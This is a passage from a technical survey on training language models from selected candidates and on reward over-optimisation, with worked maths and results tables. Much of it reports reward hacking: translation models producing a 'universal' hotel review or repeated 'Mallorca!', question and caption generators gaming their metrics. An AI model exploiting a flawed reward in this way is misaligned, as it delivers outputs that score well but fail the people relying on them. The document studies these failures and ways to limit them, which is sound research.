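For each prompt, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples $K$ responses, scores them with a network trained to predict human preferences, and fine-tunes the model on only the highest-scoring one, as if a person had written it. The updated model then generates the next round of responses. The method uses only the ranking of the responses, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. Generation, scoring and training can run one after another, so RAFT also needs less memory than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which typically keeps four networks loaded.

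To see what this training favours, let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's outputs that have a lower reward than $y$. Ignoring ties, $y$ is the best of $K$ samples with probability $K\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\,F(y)^{K-1}$, so the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\,K\,F(y)^{K-1}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

With $K = 16$, an output at the 99th percentile of reward has a weight of 13.8, one at the 90th percentile has 3.3, and one at the median has 0.0005. No weight is negative, so training lowers the probability of a bad output only by raising the probability of the selected outputs.

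Edunov and colleagues had tried a similar idea on beam lists. They took the candidate with the highest BLEU as a substitute reference and maximised its share of the list's total probability. This also lowers the probability of the other candidates, which plain fine-tuning on the best candidate does not do. In their translation tests, this loss and three others performed slightly worse than minimum risk training. They point out that the best candidate may be only marginally better than the next one, and that minimum risk training can raise the probability of several good candidates at once.

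### Training for the best of k attempts

Selecting winners makes most sense when the user will also select. A programmer can generate several programs and keep one that passes the tests. The matching measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

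For any one prompt, the gradient points in the same direction as in ordinary training and differs only in size. Training concentrates on hard prompts because, with $k = 8$, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time has a weight of 5.6, while one that it solves half the time has a weight of 0.06.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived unbiased estimates of this gradient and of the equivalent gradient for graded rewards, where the objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among $k$ samples. The table gives their results on competition mathematics as percentages.

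| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | $k = 1$ | 22.2 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | $k = 8$ | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $k = 1$ | 51.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $k = 8$ | 48.6 | 61.9 |

Pass@1 falls even though the two objectives agree on each prompt taken alone. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to shared parameters. An update that helps with one prompt can hurt another, and if the hard prompts are the ones that conflict with the rest, giving them more weight lowers average single-attempt accuracy. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing $k$ during training can improve both pass@1 and pass@$k$.

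A simple estimate of the max@k gradient gives every output in a group credit for the group's highest reward, so a poor output gains when it appears beside a good one. *RSPO* (2025) calls this hitchhiking. For example, if one of four samples is correct and $k = 2$, the basic estimator of Walder and Karkhanis gives the correct sample a reward of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.17. They say that rewarding wrong samples encourages exploration. This credit does not change the average gradient, because the estimate is unbiased.

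Another method credits each output only with the amount by which it beats the best of $k-1$ others, so the three wrong samples in the example get no credit. But the credit is still never negative, and Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues show in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) that this leaves avoidable variance. They subtract a baseline computed without the output in question, which makes the advantages in each group sum to zero and makes the weaker outputs less likely. On Llama 3.2 3B, this cut the variance of the gradient by 77.4% on average. Pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.4% on the same model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

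### What the discarded outputs would have taught

With a right-or-wrong reward, ignoring the wrong answers makes a difference because the model trains on a limited number of samples. The probabilities of all right and wrong answers sum to one, so raising the total for right answers is the same objective as lowering the total for wrong ones. But reinforcing a sampled right answer lowers the probability of every other output, including right answers that were not sampled. Penalising a sampled wrong answer spreads its probability over all the alternatives, in proportion to their current probabilities.

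In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers to each and either rewarding only the right answers or penalising only the wrong ones. Rewarding right answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@$k$ below the original model's for $k$ above 8. Penalising wrong answers improved pass@$k$ at nearly every $k$ up to 256 and kept the model's output about as varied as before.

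Training only on wrong answers may not be enough for other models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that training only on right answers quickly reduces entropy. But on the version of Qwen2.5-7B it used, training only on wrong answers merely matched a variant of GRPO at pass@32. Using either kind alone also harmed the model's reasoning as training went on.

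Training on only the highest-reward candidates gives single-attempt accuracy surprisingly close to that of methods that also use the other candidates. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared several methods, sampling four answers per problem. One of them, RAFT++, fine-tunes on only the correct answers, using GRPO's clipped probability ratio. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

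| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Right only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Right only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | All | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | All | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | All, but only from problems with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its entropy then settled at a low level, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy more stable and improved the later results, which supports the view that the loss of diversity caused the slowdown.

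Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE to problems on which all four answers are wrong. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE makes all four answers less likely without indicating a better one, whereas GRPO gives them an advantage of zero. Removing these problems improved REINFORCE considerably. However, the explanation is incomplete, because subtracting each problem's mean reward also gives these answers zero advantage, and that change alone did not raise the reward in their tests.

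*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that keeping every correct answer also tilts training towards easy prompts. With eight samples per prompt, a prompt with a 50% success rate contributes four correct answers on average, and one with a 5% success rate contributes 0.4. Pass@k training instead tilts towards hard prompts. Keeping only the highest-reward answer to each prompt, as Dong and colleagues do, avoids the tilt towards easy prompts but sometimes trains on a bad answer because the other samples were worse.

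### Keeping the best and the worst

Discarding answers can still save time, because generating an answer often takes less time than training on it. A graphics processor can generate hundreds of answers in parallel, while the update needs much more memory per answer. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a three-billion-parameter model. Generating 512 answers at once instead of 8 cut the time per token by a factor of 21, but updates ran out of memory above 32 answers per processor.

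PODS generates $n$ answers (rollouts) and trains on the subset of $m$ whose rewards have the largest variance. Swapping a chosen answer for one whose reward is further from the mean on the same side never lowers the variance, so the best subset always consists of some of the answers with the highest rewards and some with the lowest. With right-or-wrong rewards, taking half from each end is optimal.

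In a comparison on grade-school mathematics, this rule beat keeping the highest rewards, a random subset, or rewards spaced evenly across the range. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why keeping only the highest rewards does badly. If 20 of 64 answers are right and the developer keeps the best 16, all 16 have equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Keeping eight right and eight wrong answers gives advantages of +1 and −1. The experiment's rewards also included points for format, so fewer rewards were tied than in this example.

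PODS reached the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO at least 1.7 times as fast across six combinations of task, model and hardware. Generating more answers helped up to about 64 per prompt, and performance declined beyond 128. Training on fewer of those answers did little harm until the number fell to about four. The selected answers no longer represent what the model typically produces, so the average update is not the gradient of expected reward. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to tasks with checkable answers.

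### Selecting moves instead of finished attempts

Selecting attempts only after they are finished works poorly for agents, models that act over several turns, because one early mistake can ruin an attempt. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets, a box pushed against the wrong wall can never be recovered. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) therefore select during the attempt in their method, *TSR* (trajectory-search rollouts).

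The beam search keeps two partial attempts. At each turn, the model proposes four actions in total, the environment carries them out, and a scoring function rates the outcomes. The search then keeps the two attempts with the highest accumulated scores. It has the same structure as beam search for text but ranks by score instead of probability. The model then trains on the surviving attempts with PPO or GRPO and needs no search after training.

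The table compares this method with keeping the best 16 of 32 complete attempts and with ordinary sampling. It shows success rates for Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent. All three methods trained only on the quarter of tasks with the most varied rewards. FrozenLake is a game of crossing slippery ice, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Attempts used in training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
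| Ordinary samples | 43.7 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Best 16 of 32 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 73.3 |
| Beam search at each turn | 52.3 | 60.7 | 85.3 |

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. On FrozenLake, generating four times as many ordinary attempts raised success only to 49.8%, while the beam search used twice the original amount. The scoring function on FrozenLake and WebShop also rewards partial progress, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information. On Sokoban the score is the game's own reward, so the 8.6-point gain there is easier to credit to the search.

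On FrozenLake, more selection eventually reduced success. The success rate was about 61% with beams of 2 to 10, but fell to 53.8% with a beam of 20 and 45.1% with a beam of 30. Djuhera and colleagues found that attempts from very wide beams differed too much from what the model would do by itself. Luck may also matter. The same move on slippery ice can lead to different squares, so the highest-scoring attempts include some in which a bad move turned out well by chance.

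### How much of the winner's lead is error

An imperfect reward has the same effect as luck. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest proxy reward among 16 candidates is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean.

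Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the proxy, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead. The winner's true quality is 1.25 above average, and the other 1.25 is error. In general, the share that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

With normal errors this share stays the same however many candidates compete, so a larger group still produces a better winner.

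Errors with a heavier tail remove this guarantee. Suppose the reward is exactly right for 19 outputs in 20 and 4.59 too high for the other, regardless of its quality. The error still has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the winner's average lead over a typical output.

| Candidates | Normal error: proxy | Normal error: true quality | Rare large error: proxy | Rare large error: true quality |
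|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 5.04 | 0.87 |

With four candidates, the rare error does less damage than the normal error because usually none of the outputs is overrated. With 16, an overrated output wins more than half the time, and 72% of the winner's lead is error. Going from 16 to 64 candidates raises the proxy reward by 1.80 but slightly lowers true quality.

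In the five-output example, D is the overrated output. The model produces it 12% of the time, but it is the sample with the highest proxy reward in 23% of sets of two and 87% of sets of 16. Keeping the highest-reward sample from each set of two gives an average proxy reward of 0.617 and an average true quality of 0.436, both a little above the model's averages of 0.519 and 0.423. With sets of 16, the average proxy reward rises to 0.861, but the average true quality falls to 0.165.

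Repeated training compounds the error because each round starts from the previous round's winners. With the rare large error and 16 candidates, 5% of the original model's outputs and 56% of the winners are overrated. If the model learned to reproduce those winners exactly, nearly every winner in the next round would be overrated.

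## Over-optimisation: how the model comes to exploit its reward

Selecting candidates by their reward amplifies the reward's errors, but training can amplify them even without selection. An output that the proxy reward scores too highly usually has a positive advantage, so the update makes it and similar outputs more probable. More of the next candidates then share its flaw and are also scored too highly. True quality can rise at first, while the model is still correcting real mistakes, and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Training past that turning point is called over-optimisation.

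### How an error in the reward spreads

Write the proxy reward as $r(y) = q(y) + e(y)$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is the error. The expected proxy reward is then $J = Q + \Delta$, the expected quality plus the expected error. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $J$ changes expected quality by

$$\eta\, \nabla Q \cdot \nabla J = \eta\,\big(\|\nabla Q\|^2 + \nabla Q \cdot \nabla \Delta\big)$$

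The first term in the brackets is never negative, so training on an imperfect reward often helps. Quality falls when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. This happens when the quickest way to raise the reward is to produce bad outputs that the reward overrates.

A very rare error in the reward can still come to dominate the trained model's output. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* with a model that completes Sudoku grids. They trained a reward model on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. In that half they deliberately included 500 invalid grids that ended in 7, and no other grid in the data ended in 7. The reward model was right on 99.3% of held-out grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was given.

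A generator trained by cross-entropy on the grids labelled valid, including those labelled valid by mistake, completed 74.7% of its test grids correctly. Training with REINFORCE on random samples raised the reward above 0.8, but about 85% of the outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. Mislabelled examples shaped most of these outputs, although they made up only 0.05% of the reward model's data.

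Labelling mistakes are one source of excessive rewards. Pang and colleagues also found that rewards could be too high because harmless features happened to go with high ratings. In one set of translations, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, and a translation model trained on those judgements put ellipses in more than three quarters of its outputs. Other errors arise where the reward model has no data. One reward model scored summaries for faithfulness, but its training data contained none shorter than seven tokens. After a summarisation model was trained on those scores, more than 90% of its summaries had at most two tokens.

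### The five-output example, with a beam refreshed at every step

The five-output example shows how a beam can first miss an overrated output and later promote it. The example uses the captioning rule with two candidates, the beam's mean reward as the baseline and a step size of 1. The search is rerun before every update. The table gives the probabilities of the five outputs at the main turning points.

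| Stage | Updates | A | B | C | D | E | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.519 | 0.423 |
| A falls level with C | 39 | 0.129 | 0.571 | 0.129 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.552 | 0.470 |
| A and C fall level with D | 51 | 0.081 | 0.703 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.054 | 0.570 | 0.506 |
| B falls level with D | 66 | 0.117 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 0.344 | 0.078 | 0.625 | 0.350 |
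| B falls level with A and C | 80 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.703 | 0.054 | 0.757 | 0.194 |

As under minimum risk training, A and C lose probability to B until both have fallen to D's probability and D enters the beam. Until then, true quality improves along with the proxy reward, because the two are equal for A, B and C.

By then D's probability has dropped by a third, but its reward is 0.9 and B's is 0.6, so each update now adds 0.075 to D's logit and subtracts 0.075 from B's. Within nine updates true quality has fallen to 0.418, lower than at the start, although the proxy reward has risen only from 0.570 to 0.591. If training continues, D's probability approaches 1, the proxy reward approaches 0.9 and true quality approaches 0.1.

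The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would not notice the exploit. The beam delayed the exploit by about 50 updates but did not prevent it. A wider beam shortens the delay. With three candidates, C falls below D after about four updates, so D enters the list, and with four candidates D is on the list from the start. A list of A and B computed once before training would never have included D, but it would also have excluded a good output with the same rank.

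### Translations that suit any sentence

The clearest case of exploitation with real beam candidates comes from translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to test six metrics as rewards. They first trained transformers by cross-entropy to translate English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned each model on one metric at a time, using 12 beam-search candidates per sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

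BLEU was one of the six metrics. The other five use pretrained language models:

- BERTScore matches the words of the translation and the reference by their meaning in context.
- BARTScore uses the probability that a language model gives to a text.
- BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are networks trained to predict human ratings. Yan and colleagues used UniTE in two forms, with and without the source sentence.

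The table shows the English-to-German results as percentage changes from the cross-entropy model. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

| Metric used as reward | That metric | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100.0 | −79.8 | −574.4 |
| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100.0 | +15.0 | −435.0 |
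| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | +1.7 | +13.4 |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1 | −31.7 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7 | −39.1 | −2.4 | −4.3 |

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15%, while BLEU fell from 28.4 to zero. The model had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German text, a rambling review that praises a hotel's location and helpful staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differs by one capital letter. Together, these two texts make up 36% of the outputs. They contain the word "hilfehilfsbereit", which doesn't exist in German.

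Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations, because they get high BLEURT scores against any reference. The hotel review scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". They also measured the variety of the outputs by the entropy of sentence frequencies. This entropy was 11.55 bits for the human references, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, and 6.58 bits for the model trained on BLEURT, the same as for a set of about 96 equally common sentences.

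BARTScore had a cruder weakness. The German-to-English model trained on it often produced "Mallorca!" over and over. The two most common versions, which differ in how many times they repeat the word, made up 278 outputs.

How badly BLEURT failed depended on the language of the output:

| Direction | Change in BLEURT (%) | Change in BLEU (%) | Updates to highest BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | +29.0 | −96.8 | 3,500 |
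| English to German | +15.0 | −100.0 | 5,750 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2 | −51.2 | 1,400 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7 | −7.1 | 550 |
| German to English | +0.4 | −1.3 | 100 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3 | −3.7 | 250 |

The translations were worst where BLEURT scores rose most. In all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT. Using BARTScore as the reward caused a collapse in every direction except Finnish to English.

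Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with similar wording, so the translation model can produce such sentences easily whatever the source. BLEURT's training data also comes partly from translation corpora, and they suggest this made it score these sentences too highly. They attribute BARTScore's failure to its use of probability, which favours text that a language model generates easily. Apart from the abundance of hotel reviews in the corpus, these explanations are conjecture, since they did not retrain either model without the reviews.

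They also did not trace how a hotel review first reached the candidate list for an unrelated sentence. It probably happened in stages. A candidate with one stock phrase may have scored slightly higher than its neighbours, and updating the shared parameters would then have made that phrase more likely for other sentences. Near the end, most candidates on a list were probably versions of the same review, so training would have compared these versions with each other. That would explain why the two most common outputs are almost identical.

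### Which metrics held up

Training on BLEU or BERTScore caused no collapse, but there was little opportunity for one. The cross-entropy models had already been chosen for their BLEU, and training raised it by less than 1% in every translation direction. BERTScore peaked within 300 updates. The COMET and UniTE results are more informative because both scores rose substantially in several directions without a collapse. Yan and colleagues suggest that these two metrics may be more robust, and note that training on one usually improved the other.

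The agreement between COMET and UniTE is weaker evidence than it looks, because both build on the same pretrained model, XLM-RoBERTa, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common base tend to move together. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a flaw that all the metrics share. When they trained on either metric, BLEU fell in every translation direction, and no human raters checked whether the translations had become worse.

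A lower BLEU score alone doesn't show that the translations were worse. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), an earlier study of BLEURT as a reward, training often reduced BLEU for translation into English from four languages. German to English fell from 30.21 to 28.94, and Japanese to English from 28.81 to 20.75. Human raters still tended to prefer the new translations for adequacy and coverage (whether any content was missing), but only coverage improved consistently. The zero for English to German does show a failure, because the model produced hotel reviews instead of translating the test sentences.

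### Questions written for the answering system

In earlier work on question generation, Yuan and colleagues used a beam of 32 to train a model to write a question from a passage and a given answer. One reward was the accuracy of a question-answering system on the generated question. Another was fluency, measured by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model. They foresaw that the model might exploit its reward by putting the answer in the question, so they blocked it from copying answer words.

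| Training reward | Answering accuracy (F1) | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 175.7 | 10.2 |
| Fluency | 61.1 | 155.6 | 9.2 |
| Answering accuracy | 74.2 | 300.9 | 10.5 |
| Both | 70.2 | 183.1 | 9.2 |
| Human-written questions | 70.5 | 87.7 | n/a |

When answering accuracy was the reward, the generated questions were easier for the answering system than human-written questions. The model often moved the question word to the end, as in "the grainger market architecture was listed in 1954 by what?" This keeps the wording close to the passage, so the answering system can match the two. That question received full marks for answering but had a perplexity of 775. BLEU rose slightly, so it did not reveal the problem. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the generator was exploiting the answering system, but they had no human ratings to check this.

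Hosking and Riedel (2019) collected the ratings in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, where three workers rated each of 300 questions from 1 to 5. They used the same model design and kinds of reward, again with beam-search outputs, and kept a cross-entropy term in the loss.

| Questions | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| After training on answering and fluency | 3.05 | 2.75 |
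| Written by people | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Both automatic scores improved while both human ratings fell. When trained on answering accuracy alone, the model wrote "who in anglicans?" for a passage in which the answer, John Wesley and Charles Wesley, comes right before the word "anglicans". The question was good enough for the answering system because it pointed to the right place in the passage. When trained on fluency alone, the model repeated a stock phrase over and over.

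The rewards had looked plausible because they correlate with human judgement, though weakly. The correlation was 0.439 between answering accuracy and rated relevance, and 0.355 between the fluency score and rated fluency. Hosking and Riedel found that the scores identified the worst questions well but hardly distinguished mediocre from good ones. Such a reward stops being useful once the model learns to avoid the worst questions.

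Training on random samples led to a similar failure. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (Xie, Pan et al., 2020) rewarded questions that an answering system answered confidently. The reward rose, but the share of questions that people judged answerable fell from 0.67 to 0.46. Questions asking "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0% of the total, probably because dates were common answers in the answering system's training data. A reward for relevance to the passage followed human ratings more closely. Training on it raised rated fluency from 3.98 to 4.24 and answerability from 0.67 to 0.70.

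### Captions that list everything twice

A metric can correlate well with human ratings of existing outputs and still fail as a reward. SPICE, a caption metric, converts each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations and compares it with one built from human captions. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) chose SPICE because, unlike older metrics, it correlated strongly with human ratings. They trained on random samples.

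The captions became long and repetitive. One caption for a picture of a fire engine described a red double-decker bus and continued "with a bus on the street in front of a bus on" until it reached the length limit. Bad grammar doesn't lower a SPICE score as long as the sentence can be parsed, so the reward did little to train the model to write well or to stop.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that apply to all these rewards. A metric should give high scores to captions that people like, and only to those. SPICE meets only the first condition. Researchers usually validate a metric on outputs from ordinary systems, which include few of the strange outputs that score well but that people don't like. Training against the metric then produces many of them.

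### The same failures in sampled translation

Recent translation systems often use a quality-estimation network as the reward, which rates a translation against its source, without a reference translation. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied RAFT with such a network, choosing the highest-rated of eight randomly sampled translations of each sentence. In one Chinese-to-English example, the correct translation received a reward of 2.84. A version in German instead of English received 4.58, and one that added five invented rules about drinking whisky received 5.60.

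Such errors were rare for most of the training and then surged. In three of four settings, the reward rose while BLEURT, used here only for evaluation, declined. The worst case was the translation model NLLB trained on less common language pairs. Its average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, while COMET, another evaluation metric, rose from 71.2 to 73.6 even though many of the outputs were in the wrong language. A metric can therefore fail to detect an exploit even when it is not the reward. BLEURT did detect this one, although it had been very easy to exploit when Yan and colleagues used it as the reward.

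More recent metrics have similar gaps. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of MetricX, which rates translations from −25 to 0 (best). When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. Language models trained on such scores with GRPO came to repeat the source sentence for some languages. *TAPO* (2026) reports the same copying with another metric, xCOMET, but found a metric based on matching characters much less vulnerable. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), a Llama model was trained with ordinary GRPO to translate into Chinese, but about 70% of its outputs were not in Chinese.

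### Curves of over-optimisation

These cases show that over-optimisation happens. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how its severity in language models depends on the amount of training and the quality of the reward. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

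They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of an output's new probability to its original one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted their results. One is for best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score, and the other is for reinforcement learning with PPO:

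$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model. Setting the derivatives to zero shows where the gold score peaks. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the improvement is gone at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

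Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar result, so KL divergence is not suitable for comparing methods. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score.

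If the errors in the proxy score were independent and normal, as in the best-of-16 calculation, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, so such errors alone can't explain the measured decline. In the five-output example, where one output is badly overrated, true quality also rises and then falls. It peaks at a KL divergence of 0.49 and has dropped to 0.194 when the divergence reaches 0.95.

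*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

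$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

They proved upper and lower bounds of this form for a simplified model in which the true rewards are normally distributed. They then tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula implies that the limit on divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that limit, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the comparisons from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 3%.

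These curves all come from sampled outputs, so although they give reason to expect a peak with beam candidates too, they don't show where it would be.

### Whether beam candidates speed up exploitation

Training on beam candidates can end in severe exploitation of the reward, as it did in experiments on translation, question generation and recommendation. In the recommendation case, *MiniOneRec* lost accuracy when it used another model's scores as a reward. Training on random samples led to comparable failures. None of these studies trained on both kinds of candidates with the same flawed reward and compared the resulting quality, so we can only infer whether beam search makes exploitation faster or slower.

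The five-output example suggests that the beam finds the exploit later. The table compares the beam of two with the exact gradient of expected reward, which random sampling follows on average. It compares them at equal proxy rewards because the number of updates depends on the step size.

| Proxy reward | True quality, beam | True quality, exact gradient | Updates, beam | Updates, exact gradient |
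|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 51 | 10 |
| 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 80 | 28 |

At a proxy reward of 0.57, training on beam candidates has improved true quality, while training with the exact gradient has already lowered it slightly. At 0.76, training on beam candidates gives lower true quality than the exact gradient.

The reversal happens because the captioning rule weights all listed candidates equally. The exact gradient weights them by probability, which slows D's rise while its probability is small. When D enters the list with a probability of 0.081, the captioning rule adds 0.075 to its logit at each update, compared with 0.027 for the exact gradient. Renormalised weights have a similar effect when the list holds little of the model's probability. If five translations together hold 5% of the probability, renormalising makes each count 20 times as much as in the exact gradient.

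Training on beam candidates also keeps reinforcing the exploit after the model already produces it most of the time. If D has a probability of 0.95, two random samples are both D 90% of the time, and with a group baseline such a pair produces no update. A beam of two always contains D and a different output, so the update raises D's logit every time.

How long beam search delays an exploit at the start depends on how probable the exploit is before training. Sampling can find an exploit anywhere in the model's distribution. With eight samples per input, an output with a probability of one in a thousand turns up for about 0.8% of inputs, or thousands of times in a large training run. A beam excludes that output for as long as enough others rank higher. But some bad outputs are probable from the start. Pang and colleagues point out that models often give high probability to repetitive text and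 to translations that are far too short. If the reward function scores such outputs too highly, beam search can include them among the candidates at the first update, without any delay.

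## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers can keep a model from exploiting its reward by adding cross-entropy to the loss, penalising movement away from the starting model, or fixing the reward. They can also watch for damage and stop training in time. Researchers have tested cross-entropy and combined metrics with beam candidates. The evidence on the other safeguards comes from training with random samples, so how well they work with a beam is less certain.

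### Mixing in cross-entropy

The usual combination is a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = w\, L_{\text{CE}} + (1-w)\, L_{\text{reward}}$$

The cross-entropy part raises the probability of the human reference at every step, whatever the reward is. Edunov and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.3. Prabhavalkar and colleagues add 0.01 times the cross-entropy to the expected number of word errors. The two weights are on different scales. The cross-entropy of a transcript sums over all its characters and can be far larger than its expected number of word errors, so a weight of 0.01 can still have a noticeable effect.

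Both groups got better results with the cross-entropy than without it. Prabhavalkar and colleagues found it important for stable training. Edunov and colleagues found that it accounted for more than half of the gain in their translation tests. They also tried applying only one of the two losses to each sentence. Choosing the loss at random gave 32.61 BLEU, compared with 32.85 for the weighted sum. Using the reward only where the model's cross-entropy was no worse than that of a fixed earlier model gave 32.79. In headline summarisation, mixing in cross-entropy raised ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs, from 17.34 to 18.05 on validation data.

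None of these rewards had led to a collapse, so the results don't show whether cross-entropy protects against a badly flawed reward. Yan and colleagues tested that using beam candidates and the BLEURT reward that had made their English-to-German model write hotel reviews. As they gave cross-entropy more weight, the other metrics fell less, and then not at all. The best values of $w$ were 0.4 and 0.6, which kept metrics such as BLEU stable while the learned metrics rose. Training on BLEURT alone and stopping before the collapse raised the learned metrics more but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

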